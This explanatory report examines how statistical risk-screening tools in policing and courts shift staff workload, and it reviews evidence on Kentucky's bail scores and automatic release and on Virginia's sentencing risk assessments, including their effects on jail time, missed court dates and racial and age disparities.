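# Automated risk screening in policing and the courts: work saved, work moved and what happens to the people screened

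## How a screening tool can save work or create it

Risk screening means sorting people, calls or cases by the predicted chance of a bad outcome, to decide who gets attention or faces restrictions. Judges in many American courts see a score for how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new offence while free before trial. Some police forces score emergency calls, unsolved crimes or people who report violence at home. Child protection agencies score calls to their hotlines, and benefit offices search payment records for signs of fraud. The prediction usually comes from a statistical model fitted to past cases, though a checklist with points can also produce it.

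Public bodies mostly adopt these tools because they have more cases than their staff can review. Staff use the scores to decide which cases to handle first, later or not at all. This may not reduce the institution's total work, because someone has to check the cases the tool flags, supervise the people placed under conditions because of their scores, and answer those who object. The people screened may lose their liberty or income, or wait for help that never comes, and processing times don't measure these effects.

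### From data to appeal

Screening runs through six steps. People work at all of them, including those that software appears to handle alone.

| Step | What happens | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Records, answers and documents go into the system | Clerks, officers, call handlers, often the person screened |
| Score | Software turns the data into a number or a risk level | Analysts or a vendor, who build, run and re-test the model |
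| Apply a threshold | Cases that score above a chosen line become flags | Managers, who choose the line |
| Review | A person checks the flag against the file | Caseworkers, detectives, judges |
| Act | The agency visits, investigates, detains, supervises or stops a payment | Police, jail and supervision staff, social workers |
| Hear challenges | The person affected disputes the result | Appeal staff, lawyers, judges and the person affected |

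The threshold is the score above which the tool marks a case for action or human review, and a marked case is called a flag. When a score is advisory, the official who reviews the case can depart from the tool's recommendation, which is called an override. When a decision is automatic, as with the automatic release of some defendants in Kentucky, the score or rule determines the outcome and no official decides the case. Downstream work is all the work that follows from a flag or a score, such as review, supervision, verification, hearings, appeals and, in Chicago, sending patrol cars to gunshot alerts.

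Budgets easily leave out data collection, because unpaid people may do part of it. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025) describes how Indiana modernised applications for food aid and for Medicaid, the public health cover for people on low incomes. The state replaced interviews by experienced caseworkers with online forms, faxed documents and a call centre full of new recruits, and applicants typed in their own details. Denials rose by 50%, and the remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes. Many of them burned out and left. Indiana had automated the intake of applications and was not scoring risk, but a screening tool that needs clean data can shift work in the same way.

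### Base rates and two kinds of error

A screening tool can flag a case in which the predicted problem is absent (a false positive) or fail to flag one in which it is present (a false negative). The number of each depends on the tool and on the base rate, which is the share of all screened cases in which the problem is present.

Take an invented agency with 10,000 cases a year and a base rate of 2%, so that 200 cases hold a real problem. Its tool catches 80% of them, which is 160, and misses 40. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,800 cases, which is 980. Staff receive 1,140 flags, and only 160 of these are right. Precision, the share of flagged cases in which the problem is present, is therefore 14%. In general

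precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

where *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of real problems that the tool catches and *f* the share of problem-free cases that it wrongly flags. If the base rate were 10%, the same tool would reach a precision of 47%. Nothing about the software would have changed. This is why a model with respectable test results can still bury its users in false positives when the thing it looks for is rare.

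Lowering the threshold misses fewer of the 200 but wrongly flags more of the 9,800, and raising it does the reverse. Agencies notice one error more than the other, and which one depends on how they use the score. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* points out that when a judge releases a defendant who then fails to appear, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come to court. This may push officials towards harsher decisions, and it leaves the false positives out of the statistics.

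People also make errors when they do the screening that a tool would replace. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated an earlier experiment in which lay people had predicted reoffending about as well as an algorithm. They got nearly the same result under the original conditions, but the algorithms did better than people in three other datasets. The gap was especially wide when participants did not get immediate feedback, which judges and caseworkers seldom get either.

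### Fewer cases, fewer hours, better results

In this field, "efficiency" can mean a smaller caseload (the number of open cases, in total or per member of staff), a smaller workload (the staff hours those cases require), or better outcomes for each hour worked (more real problems found, or fewer people wrongly held). An agency may improve one of these and worsen another. Some critics reject efficiency as a measure altogether. Chen (2025), in *Dispelling Myths of AI and Efficiency*, a brief from the research and advocacy institute Data & Society, argues that government exists to deliver services for the public good and that a narrow pursuit of efficiency has historically got in the way of this. The objection is strong against cost-cutting as a goal but weaker against the third meaning, which already includes the quality of the service.

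For workload, the accounting is short:

hours saved = hours of the old first look − hours spent on flags − hours spent on challenges − hours spent running the tool

Before the invented agency had the tool, its staff spent 30 minutes reviewing each of its 10,000 cases. With the tool, they spend two hours on each flag, one in ten wrongly flagged people appeals, and each appeal takes ten hours. The last column shows a worse tool, which still catches 160 real problems but wrongly flags 20% of the cases without one.

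| | Human look at every case | Tool that wrongly flags 10% | Tool that wrongly flags 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that staff examine | 10,000 | 1,140 | 2,120 |
| Hours on first look or flags | 5,000 | 2,280 | 4,240 |
| Appeals | not counted | 98 | 196 |
| Hours on appeals | not counted | 980 | 1,960 |
| Total hours | 5,000 | 3,260 | 6,200 |
| Saving before running costs | | 1,740 | −1,200 |

The better tool saves about a third of the hours people would need to examine every case, while the worse one adds 1,200 hours. A tool breaks even at a wrongful flag rate of about 16%. If an agency with the worse tool published only the number of cases examined, it could report a 79% drop in a year when its total workload rose by 24%.

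The saving also depends on whose hours are counted. If the screening office counts only its own time, the better tool cuts its work from 5,000 hours to 2,280, a saving of 54%, while the 980 hours of appeals appear in the budget of a tribunal or a court. No budget includes the time that appellants spend on their own cases.

The remaining saving of 1,740 hours is roughly one full-time post, so hiring a single analyst to maintain the model would use it up. Running the tool also creates less visible work. Chen cites a hospital system for detecting sepsis that at first interrupted clinicians as they treated patients, and that could succeed only once its designers had built the supporting work of staff into it.

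The example understates the tool's benefit by assuming that the old system led to no appeals. If 98 people a year had appealed against human decisions too, at ten hours each, the old system would have taken 5,980 hours and the break-even rate would rise to about 19%. The example also overstates the benefit, because neither total includes the 40 real problems that the tool misses. If the old system would have found them all, and each later takes the agency 44 hours, the saving disappears. A missed case of domestic violence may take far more hours than that and do other harm as well.

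If we still assume that human reviewers make no mistakes, the old system found 4 real problems per 100 hours, the better tool finds 4.9 and the worse one finds 2.6. The better tool finds more per hour, but it finds only 160 problems in total, compared with 200 under the old system. Unless the agency uses the hours it saves to look for the other 40, more people will go without help.

Much also depends on what happens after a tool flags a case. For more than a decade, the US Social Security Administration has used a model to pick out disability claims that are very likely to succeed and have medical evidence available, and its staff review those claims first. Shorey reports that experts count this among the most successful uses of such tools in government. A wrong flag does little harm, because it brings the claimant an earlier human review, with no accusation and hardly anything to appeal.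 But the programme favours people with common conditions, and faster handling of complicated claims, such as those involving mental health, still depends on solving problems like understaffing.

### Work that comes back

Some of the cases that triage puts aside return. The British management consultant John Seddon coined the term failure demand for this, meaning demand that arises because a service failed to do something, or failed to do it properly, the first time. *NI 14 (‘Avoidable Contact’)* (Seddon, 2009) traces the idea to a company that sold computer equipment by telephone in the 1980s, where about half of the incoming calls concerned problems such as wrong deliveries and unclear bills. An organisation that counts every call as work to do will think its service is busy when it is failing. Failure demand can also fall on other organisations' budgets. In Seddon's example, mistakes at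 the British tax authority sent people to local councils, advice charities, legal services and the courts.

Seddon, who sells consultancy on removing avoidable contacts, put their share of all contacts with councils and police forces as high as 80 or 90%. Closer measurement has produced a lower figure. Walley and Jennison-Phillips, in *Service quality in policing*, had officers in Gloucestershire, a mostly rural English county, review 534 non-urgent incidents from two weeks in February 2017. The officers listened to the original calls, read the logs and noted every repeat contact or visit that better handling would have made unnecessary, known as failure demand. About 30% of the incidents had at least one, and some had seven. The incidents had needed 815 actions and failure demand added 353 more, so 30% of all police actions on them were rework.

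The main cause was the way the force prioritised its work, which led it to postpone non-urgent incidents. In the worst case, a woman suspected of shoplifting assaulted a shop assistant and fled, leaving behind a handbag containing her identification. Police did not come before the shop closed. The suspect returned twice to ask for the bag, which led to further calls, and after 11 days the police had neither collected the evidence nor arrested anyone. The officers judged that 76% of callers were fully satisfied when there was no failure demand, compared with 58% when there was some.

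These are one force's judgements of its own work over a fortnight, and they count actions, not hours. Difficult incidents may also both need more contacts and leave callers less satisfied, whatever order police take them in. Still, the study measured the avoidable demand that the accounting above leaves out, and found a good deal of it in a system where people graded the calls. Software that postponed the same cases faster would have the same problem. The problem is also hard to remove. Morris and Walley (2021), in *Implementing failure demand reduction as part of a demand management strategy*, followed the same force through a series of changes that began in July 2017, and the force had not eliminated all of the avoidable demand. They attribute the habit of postponing cases to the way police are funded. A business can expand when paying customers arrive, but a police force gets its budget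 in advance, so it handles extra demand through thresholds, priorities and refusals, and some of that demand moves to other agencies.

### Better aim with the same capacity

The optimistic case for screening rests more on making better decisions than on saving hours. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied what would happen if an algorithm's predictions determined bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at liberty. This is hard to estimate because court data show what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done if released. However, cases are assigned to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The behaviour of the additional people whom lenient judges release therefore gives some idea of how the strict judges' detainees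 would have behaved.

In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants jailed, or jailing fell by up to 41.9% with no change in crime. Every category of crime declined, including violent crime, and the policy could reduce racial disparities at the same time. These large potential gains fit the third meaning of efficiency, which is getting better results from the same number of jail beds or the same results from fewer. Kleinberg and colleagues did not set out to count the hours staff would spend collecting data, hearing disputes about the scores or supervising the additional people released.

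*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) models an agency that cannot serve everyone. The agency has a fixed budget of *B* places for a larger number of people, *N*, whom it has sorted into ranked categories. Ranking changes who receives a place but not how many places there are. The agency serves the top category in full, then the next, until it reaches a category too large for the remaining places. Everyone in that category has an equal chance of getting one, and everyone below it gets nothing.

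Their main result concerns groups that are spread unevenly across the categories. Suppose that 40% of one group and 1% of another receive help, and that a slightly larger budget raises both figures by one percentage point. The gap stays at 39 points, but the favoured group goes from being 40 times as likely to receive help as the other group to about 20 times as likely. A small budget cut can likewise double the ratio. Officials who track the gap in percentage points will see no change in either case, but people competing for a place may notice the change in their relative chances.

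Moon and Guha used 2024 data from the shelters of a large North American city, ranked families above single adults, and assumed there was housing for 5% of the shelter population. Refugees then had a 5.5% chance of being housed and non-refugees 4.4%, a relative advantage of 26% for refugees, even though the ranking did not use refugee status. Reserving 70% of places for families and 30% for single adults cut the advantage to 13%.

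The model is deliberately simple. It covers a single round of allocation, leaves out officials' discretion, and does not compare ranking with a lottery or a queue. It also assumes, rather than shows, that ranking adds no capacity. An agency whose tool really saved hours could use them to serve more people, and *B* would grow. Kleinberg and colleagues' result still holds, because they also held capacity fixed and claimed only better targeting. Moon and Guha's argument undercuts the use of a ranking tool to justify budget cuts with the promise of "doing more with less", because cuts are what make the relative gaps large.

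### The official and the score

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, raise another problem with simulations. Most studies that predict gains implicitly assume that the algorithm replaces human judgement. In practice, officials usually make the final decision, so the results depend on how they use the score.

Reviewers may rely on the tool too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. People affected by it follow wrong advice and overlook problems that the system has failed to flag. In the workload figures, this looks like time saved. If reviewers in the invented agency took 20 minutes to agree with each flag instead of two hours to check it, review would take 380 hours instead of 2,280, and the 980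 people wrongly flagged would have to appeal to correct the errors.

The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Green and Chen (2019) gave participants pretrial case files with and without a risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. But *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that members of the American public followed incorrect algorithmic advice in only 9% of trials, and West Point cadets in 3.9%. Both groups more often ignored correct advice.

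Alon-Barkat and Busuioc likewise found no general automation bias in three experiments on public-sector decisions. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, with no significant difference between advice from an algorithm and advice from a human expert. The officials in the last experiment did not show this pattern, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute to greater awareness of discrimination after the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Experiments like these use invented decisions with little at stake, so they cannot establish how a judge with a full docket or a caseworker with a target will behave.

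To measure a tool's effect, researchers have to study real agencies before and after they adopt it, often with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how an outcome changed among the cases that the tool covered, and subtract the change over the same period among similar cases that it did not cover. The result is the tool's effect, provided that the outcome would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants in Virginia who were eligible for a risk assessment with those who were not, before and after the courts introduced it. The method would work for staff hours as well as for crime or jail terms, if somebody had recorded the hours before agencies adopted the tool.

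## Kentucky: bail scores that judges could ignore, then automatic release

Kentucky has used risk scores at bail in two ways. House Bill 463 (HB 463), a 2011 law, required judges to consider a score but left them free to depart from it. Administrative Release, which the state's Supreme Court phased in between 2013 and 2017, let court staff automatically release low-risk people charged with minor offences, without consulting a judge.

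In *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (2025), the economist Albright evaluates Kentucky's automatic release reform and describes the three kinds of bail that judges there can set. Release on recognizance requires no money. Unsecured bail also lets the defendant go home, but sets a sum that the court may claim if the defendant misses a court date or commits a new offence. Money bail keeps the defendant in jail until someone pays. In most states a bail bond company will put up the money for a fee, usually 10% of the bail. Kentucky outlawed that business in 1976, so defendants there depend on their own savings or on people they know.

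### A score and a phone call

After an arrest, a pretrial officer employed by the courts interviews the defendant and calculates the risk score. Within 24 hours of booking, the officer telephones a judge and describes the defendant, the alleged offence and the level of risk. The judge decides in a few minutes. No prosecutor reviews the case first, and the defendant is not on the line.

Albright (2024) explains in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* how the score worked when HB 463 took effect. The state's pretrial agency had fitted a statistical model to its own court records and turned the result into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Most concerned criminal history, such as an earlier missed court date or a pending case. Others concerned the current charge and whether the defendant had a verified local address and a means of support. Each answer could add points, and a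 total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Officers told judges the level but not the points, so a judge could not distinguish a defendant with 6 points from one with 13.

A short call leaves little room for explanation. The Intercept (2020) reported the case of Demontez Campbell, whom police arrested for burglary in 2018 after what he described as a domestic dispute at a house in Hardin County. A pretrial officer told him that the state's algorithm had evaluated him. He had a record of theft and drug charges, none of them violent at that point, and he came from Louisville, about an hour's drive away. The authorities considered him a flight risk, although he lived in the house where police had arrested him.

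### What the 2011 law changed

Judges already heard risk levels before HB 463. From 8 June 2011, they also received a recommendation to set no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The law recommended nothing for high-risk defendants. A judge who rejected the recommendation had to give the officer a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

The legislature set a threshold that recommended bail without money in far more cases than judges had been granting it. About 90% of cases scored low or moderate, but judges had been setting bail without money in only 32% of cases. To match existing practice, the recommendation would have had to cover scores below 4 instead of scores below 14. A model can rank defendants by risk, but the share who should go free is a political choice, which Kentucky made when it picked the threshold.

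Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) was the first study of the law's results. Stevenson used records of more than a million Kentucky criminal cases and an interrupted time series, which tracks an outcome over time and looks for a break at the date of a reform. Bail decisions changed considerably after the law, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Both changes then faded as judges went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and new offences before trial also increased.

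The large change in bail decisions freed few people, partly because money bail does not keep everyone in jail. Among the minor cases that Albright later examined, 49% of defendants with money bail left within a day. A judge who drops the requirement in such a case saves the defendant some money but hardly changes the time in jail.

Kentucky Pretrial Services, which ran the assessments, gave a more favourable account. Its *Kentucky Pretrial Services Legislative Impact Report* (2012) compared the year before the law with the year after and found that monitored conditional releases had risen and pretrial failures had fallen. But the agency was reporting on its own work and compared only two years. Stevenson's interrupted time series deserves more weight, though HB 463 changed many parts of Kentucky's criminal justice system at once, and a break in the series cannot show which change caused it.

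The advisory score saved almost no work. The officer still interviewed the defendant, calculated the score and phoned the judge, who still made the decision. Judges who overrode the recommendation now had to give a reason. Pretrial staff also had more people to supervise, because monitored releases rose. Neither Stevenson nor Albright measured staff hours.

### Why judges followed a recommendation that told them nothing new

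Albright used a change in June 2011 to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a score. From that month some scores came with a recommendation, while the checklist stayed the same from March 2011 to June 2013. The study covers about 131,000 initial bail decisions and uses high-risk cases, which never came with a recommendation, as the comparison group.

Bail without money rose by 15 to 20 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk cases as soon as the law took effect, but did not rise similarly among high-risk cases. The recommendation's estimated effect was 10 to 15 percentage points. Albright also compared defendants who scored just below 14 points with those who scored 14 or just above. Judges already treated the two groups differently because one was labeled "moderate" and the other "high", so Albright subtracted the gap that existed before the law. This left an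 increase of about 50% in lenient decisions for defendants near the cutoff.

Since judges had known the risk levels all along, the recommendation gave them no new information about any defendant. Albright's explanation is that it changed the price of a visible mistake. Suppose that *p* is the chance that a defendant released without money bail will miss court or reoffend, and *B* the blame the judge would then face. Let *q* be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and *J* the cost the judge attaches to that. The judge demands money when

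*q* × *J* < *p* × *B*

Suppose that for one judge *q* is 40%, *J* is 3, *p* is 15% and *B* is 10. The judge's expected loss is 1.2 from jailing and 1.5 from leniency, so the judge sets money bail. If the legislature has recommended release, the judge can share the blame with it, and *B* might fall to 7. The expected loss from leniency is then 1.05, so the judge releases the defendant, although nobody's estimate of the risk has changed.

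The evidence fits this account but doesn't prove it. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought a legislature was entitled to set the standard, regardless of the effect on their own reputations. Albright does cite reports that New York judges routinely announced in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Either way, an agency that adopts a score has to decide what advice to attach to it, and that decision can matter as much as the model's accuracy.

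The recommendation helped Black defendants less than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges responded to it differently. Judges who handled more Black defendants were less likely to change their decisions, perhaps because they felt the recommendation protected them less in more racially mixed places. The racial gap could therefore widen even if each judge treated Black and white defendants alike. A common score was supposed to make decisions more uniform across the state, but local differences persisted because judges could override it.

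### Release without a judge

Under Administrative Release, judges could no longer override the score for a limited group of defendants. The programme was meant to reserve resources for higher-risk cases. A few counties began a pilot in September 2013, about 80 of the state's 120 counties joined during 2016, and the programme became compulsory statewide in January 2017. By then the courts had replaced the old checklist with the Public Safety Assessment, a points system that Kentucky used to produce a combined score from 2 to 12.

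A case had to meet three conditions:

- The arrest was an ordinary one. Arrests on a bench warrant or for breaking release conditions, for example, did not count.
- Every charge was on a list of non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours, such as shoplifting, disorderly conduct or driving without insurance.
- The defendant scored below 8. Someone under 23 who had missed court once in the past two years and had served a sentence for a misdemeanour would score exactly 8 and go to a judge.

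About 75% of cases had a low enough score, but only 34% involved eligible charges, and 21% met all three conditions. So the list of charges excluded far more people than the algorithm did. A rule that ignored the score and looked only at charges and the type of arrest might have freed many of the same people, so it is unclear how much the risk scores themselves achieved in Kentucky.

Albright used difference-in-differences, comparing eligible defendants with ineligible ones in the same county. The data cover 99 counties from July 2014 to November 2017. The comparison could mislead if police had started to arrest more people, or if officers had chosen charges or adjusted scores to steer defendants into or out of the programme. Albright found no evidence of any of these, and judges did not become harsher towards the defendants they still handled.

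| Outcome for eligible defendants | Before the programme | Estimated effect | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release on recognizance | 19.8% | +50.5 points | |
| Money bail | 32.9% | −20.6 points | $3.2 million less bail required |
| Release within one day | 76.6% | +13.7 points | |
| Average time in jail | 48.9 hours | −20.7 hours | 223,000 fewer hours |
| Missed court date | 10.7% | +3.3 points | 364 more |
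| Rearrest before trial | 8.4% | +0.7 points, not statistically significant | 79 more |

The paper gives the fall in jail time as 42% in some passages and 43% in others. The statistical estimate is 42.4%, while the drop of 223,000 hours is 42.9% of the roughly 520,000 hours that eligible defendants spent in jail in the year before the programme. The difference is trivial. Both figures cover only the eligible fifth of cases, and neither is comparable with the similar figure in the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, which concerned the share of all defendants whom judges jailed.

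The "before" column also suggests that little of HB 463's effect had lasted. Three or more years after the law recommended against money bail for most defendants, judges still required it from a third of people with low scores and minor charges. In counties that joined in January 2017, release on recognizance for eligible defendants rose from about 20% to 90% once judges were no longer involved. In counties that joined earlier, the effect grew over time, which court staff attributed to better administration.

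The advisory score initially moved more people off money bail than the automatic rule did, but the automatic rule had a stronger effect on each person it covered. HB 463, the advisory-score law, raised the share of defendants given bail without money by 10 to 15 percentage points across 90% of cases, or 9 to 13 extra defendants in every 100. Administrative Release, the automatic rule, cut the share given money bail by about 21 percentage points across 21% of cases, or roughly 4 defendants in every 100.

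Even within this low-risk group, judges could tell who was more reliable. Albright estimates that defendants released on recognizance only because of the programme missed court 19.7% of the time, about twice the rate of those whom judges had already been releasing that way. But removing bail conditions changed whether a defendant came to court in only 6.5% of the cases the programme affected.

The effects also depended on the kind of bail the programme replaced. For every 100 people spared money bail, which was typically a few hundred dollars, about 47 more left jail within a day. About 12 more missed a court date and between 4 and 5 more faced a new arrest, though the arrest estimate was statistically significant under only one of Albright's two methods. Replacing unsecured bail had almost no effect on court attendance or rearrest. The judges' work on those cases had delayed release without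 measurable benefit.

Racial gaps had widened under HB 463, but they narrowed among eligible defendants. In this group, the gap in money bail between Black and white defendants fell from 10 percentage points to 2, and the gap between unemployed and employed defendants fell from 8.4 points to 0.7. Across all defendants, the change was much smaller, because the programme covered so few cases and white defendants qualified slightly more often than Black defendants (21.5% against 19.1%).

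### Where the saving lies

The programme removed the phone call and the judge's decision but kept the interview and the scoring, which probably take longer. In a presentation on its pretrial work, the Kentucky Court of Justice (2026) lists the sources its staff search to verify criminal records, including the court's own database, electronic warrants, the national crime database, websites in other states and the websites of local jails.

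Albright's figures work out to roughly 11,000 eligible arrests a year. If each call took five minutes and the programme had eliminated all the calls, judges would have saved about 900 hours a year in total, and officers the same. But there were also 364 additional missed court dates. If each required five hours of work in total from judges, clerks, lawyers and others, that would use up all the staff time saved.

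Nobody recorded how long a missed date takes to handle, but Albright estimates its cost at $560, Bierie's 2007 figure for a minor court hearing, and puts a day in a Kentucky county jail at $35.95. An appendix to the paper estimates that about $330,000 a year was saved on jail and $215,600 was spent on extra hearings, a net saving of about $115,000. The appendix counts 385 missed dates a year rather than 364, which makes little difference. If most of the $560 is staff pay, a hearing takes more than five hours of work at any hourly cost below $112, and the courts may well have ended up with more work. Albright notes that $560 may be too high, since a court can sometimes dismiss or decide a minor case without the defendant.

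The jail saving is uncertain too. The daily rate of $35.95 is an average that includes buildings and guards, which a jail pays for whether or not a particular bed is full. The programme freed the equivalent of 25.5 beds across 99 counties, or about a quarter of a bed in each, which is too little for any county to dismiss a guard. If an empty bed saved less than about $23 a day, the extra hearings would cost more than the jails saved. The calculation also leaves out the cost of any additional rearrests. Any saving would go to the county jails, while the extra hearings would take up the courts' time and come out of a different budget.

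The large, well-measured benefit went to the people screened, who spent almost a day less in jail on average. Earlier research that Albright cites found that jail before trial makes a conviction more likely and formal employment less likely. The eligible group as a whole spent 26 fewer days in jail for each additional missed court date. People who missed court could face a warrant, a contempt charge or a fine. Court reminders, which other studies have found to improve attendance, might have prevented some of the missed dates.

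Whether the exchange was worth it also depends on how one weighs jail against crime. Albright's uncertain estimate implies one additional violent rearrest for every 273 days of jail avoided. In a survey by Stevenson and Mayson (2022), the median respondent considered three days in jail about as bad as being robbed. By that standard the programme was a clear improvement, even at the upper end of the statistical uncertainty. But the survey asked people to imagine both experiences happening to them, and voters who expect to be robbed but never arrested may weigh them differently.

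### The programme after 2017

In December 2017 the courts began basing eligibility on the separate scores for missed court dates and new offences instead of the combined score. In April 2020 the Supreme Court expanded the programme to reduce the spread of COVID-19 in jails. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy (2020), which wanted the emergency rules made permanent, argued from court data that releasing more people had not compromised public safety. But the pandemic disrupted policing and court schedules, so results from that year are weak evidence of what the same rules would do in normal times.

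Automatic release continues under another name. The court's orders of 2015 to 2017 authorised an "Administrative Release Program". The Kentucky Court of Justice's *Administrative Orders* list amended versions of a "Pre-Arraignment Release Protocol" in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and none of the first 14 orders of 2026 replaces it. According to the Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services* page, the protocol still allows eligible people to leave without an officer presenting their case to a judge. For everyone else, the Public Safety Assessment remains advisory, and judges must also weigh the factors listed in state law. Albright's data end in November 2017, before the scoring rules changed, so the estimates of jail time and missed court dates do not cover the version now in force.

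## Virginia: sentencing scores and the staff work behind a risk score

Virginia uses risk scores at two stages of a criminal case. Soon after an arrest, local agencies score people in jail to advise judges on bail. After a conviction, prosecutors or probation officers score some defendants to advise judges on the sentence. Judges can depart from the advice at both stages. Economists have measured how the sentencing scores affected defendants, and fieldwork on the bail score describes the staff who produce it.

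### The lowest-risk quarter

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, required people to serve at least 85% of their sentences and lengthened the sentences for violent crime. Because these changes would fill prison beds, the legislature also set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and it told a new Sentencing Commission to identify those with the lowest risk. The state hoped the risk score would save prison space, and nobody expected it to save staff time.

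The commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders to see which traits best predicted a new felony conviction within three years of their return to the community. It turned the results into a points sheet covering the offence, criminal record, age, gender, employment and marital status. As Stevenson and Doleac point out, being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier terms in jail or prison added only nine. After a pilot, courts across the state began using the sheet in July 2002.

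The risk assessment applied to people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the ordinary sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. A prosecutor or probation officer filled in the worksheets. If the total fell below the threshold, they ticked the box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover page. Someone facing more than a year in prison could then get probation or a shorter term in jail, and someone facing jail could get probation or another sentence without jail time.

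Virginia judges must explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines. But the ticked box only widened the range of sentences that complied, so a judge could ignore it and impose the usual prison term without explanation. Kentucky judges had to give at least a brief explanation. Most Virginia convictions also came from guilty pleas, often with a sentence that the prosecutor and the defence had already agreed, so prosecutors had a large say in whether the score mattered. About 30% of the defendants who seemed eligible had no score. Some were probably ineligible for reasons missing from the data, but commission staff said that officials were less likely to complete the sheet when a plea deal fixed the sentence.

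### Shorter sentences for some, longer for others

Stevenson and Doleac first tested whether the box influenced sentences. They compared defendants who scored just below the threshold with those who scored just above it, since the two groups differed little except in the recommendation. Defendants just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Still, judges followed only 44% of the recommendations for diversion, and they diverted 16% of the defendants whose box was empty.

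In a difference-in-differences analysis of cases from mid-1999 to mid-2004, the tool changed neither the share of eligible defendants sent to jail or prison nor the average length of their sentences. But sentences got about 7% shorter for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and about 10% longer for the fifth with the highest.

The tool could only recommend leniency, but judges seem to have treated an empty recommendation box as a warning, which would explain the longer sentences. Suppose 400 of 1,000 defendants have a ticked box, and it raises their chance of diversion by 3 percentage points. Judges then divert 12 more of them. If an empty box lowers the chance by 2 points for the other 600, judges divert 12 fewer of that group, and the same number of people go to prison as before.

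Moving prison time from low-risk to high-risk people should still have reduced crime, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Their main estimate was that the share of defendants with a new felony conviction within three years rose by about one percentage point, from a starting level of 12 to 16% among nonviolent offenders. Few of their results using other measures and periods were statistically significant. The most favourable was a slight fall in new felony charges over five to seven years, but sentences in that sample had also grown by about 4%, which could itself reduce new charges by keeping people in prison longer. The version of the study published in 2024 also reports no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

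The evidence suggests that prison did not cancel the benefit by making people more likely to offend. Defendants just above the threshold, who got more prison time, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years, and the difference was still 6 points after seven years.

The score was a weak predictor, accounting for less than 2% of the variation in who reoffended. Still, among people who stayed out of jail, the reoffending rate was about 14 percentage points higher in the riskiest tenth than in the safest tenth. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model that predicted no better, so a more sophisticated formula probably would not have made the policy succeed.

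Judges also paid less attention to the tool over time. The gap in sentences at the threshold was largest in the first two years and statistically indistinguishable from zero in most later periods, a decline like the one after Kentucky's 2011 law. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of Virginia's judges always or almost always considered the score.

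In 2013 Virginia replaced the points sheet with separate ones for drug offences and for theft and fraud. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) covers 4,225 scored defendants. Officials recommended 49% of them for an alternative sentence, and judges followed 49.3% of those recommendations. About 24% of everyone scored therefore received a recommended alternative, close to the legislature's original target of a quarter. But a third of the alternatives included a jail term in place of prison, and judges would have diverted some of these people without a score. The original tool also produced many diversions, but incarceration did not fall.

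### Why judges spared the young

Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so almost every risk tool gives it a lot of weight. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Young people are more impulsive and more easily influenced by their friends, which makes them less to blame, and many stop offending as they grow up. Youth therefore raises a defendant's risk score while lowering the punishment a judge thinks the defendant deserves.

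Virginia's judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to give a diversion to defendants under 23 than to older defendants with the same score and the same guideline sentence. The tool still left young defendants worse off than before, because so few of them scored as low risk. Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation.

| Change relative to the comparison group | After the tool arrived | If judges had always followed it |
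|---|---|---|
| Under-23s: chance of jail or prison | +4 points | +15 points |
| Under-23s: sentence length | +12% | about +45% |
| Black defendants: chance of jail or prison | no detectable change | +3.7 points |
| Black defendants: sentence length | no detectable change | +8%, not statistically significant |

The comparison groups are older defendants and white defendants. The study's introduction gives the simulated rise in young people's sentences as 53%, but the later section on the simulation gives about 45%. Both figures are several times the actual rise.

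Some judges may release a 19-year-old knowing that the risk is high. Better predictions would not change their minds, so the possible gain from a tool is smaller than simulations like the one by Kleinberg and colleagues suggest. Those simulations assume that a judge who releases a high-risk person has misjudged the risk. The argument is strongest for sentencing, where judges are supposed to consider blame. Bail is supposed to concern only future conduct, but Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to be reluctant to jail teenagers at that stage too.

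Black defendants also scored higher on average. Among defendants with the same guideline sentence, White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to count as low risk, mainly because of differences in earlier incarceration, employment, gender and marital status. Still, racial gaps in sentencing did not clearly change statewide, probably because judges had been sentencing Black defendants more harshly before the tool existed. The estimate is imprecise, so Black defendants' sentences may have seen a relative increase of up to 12%.

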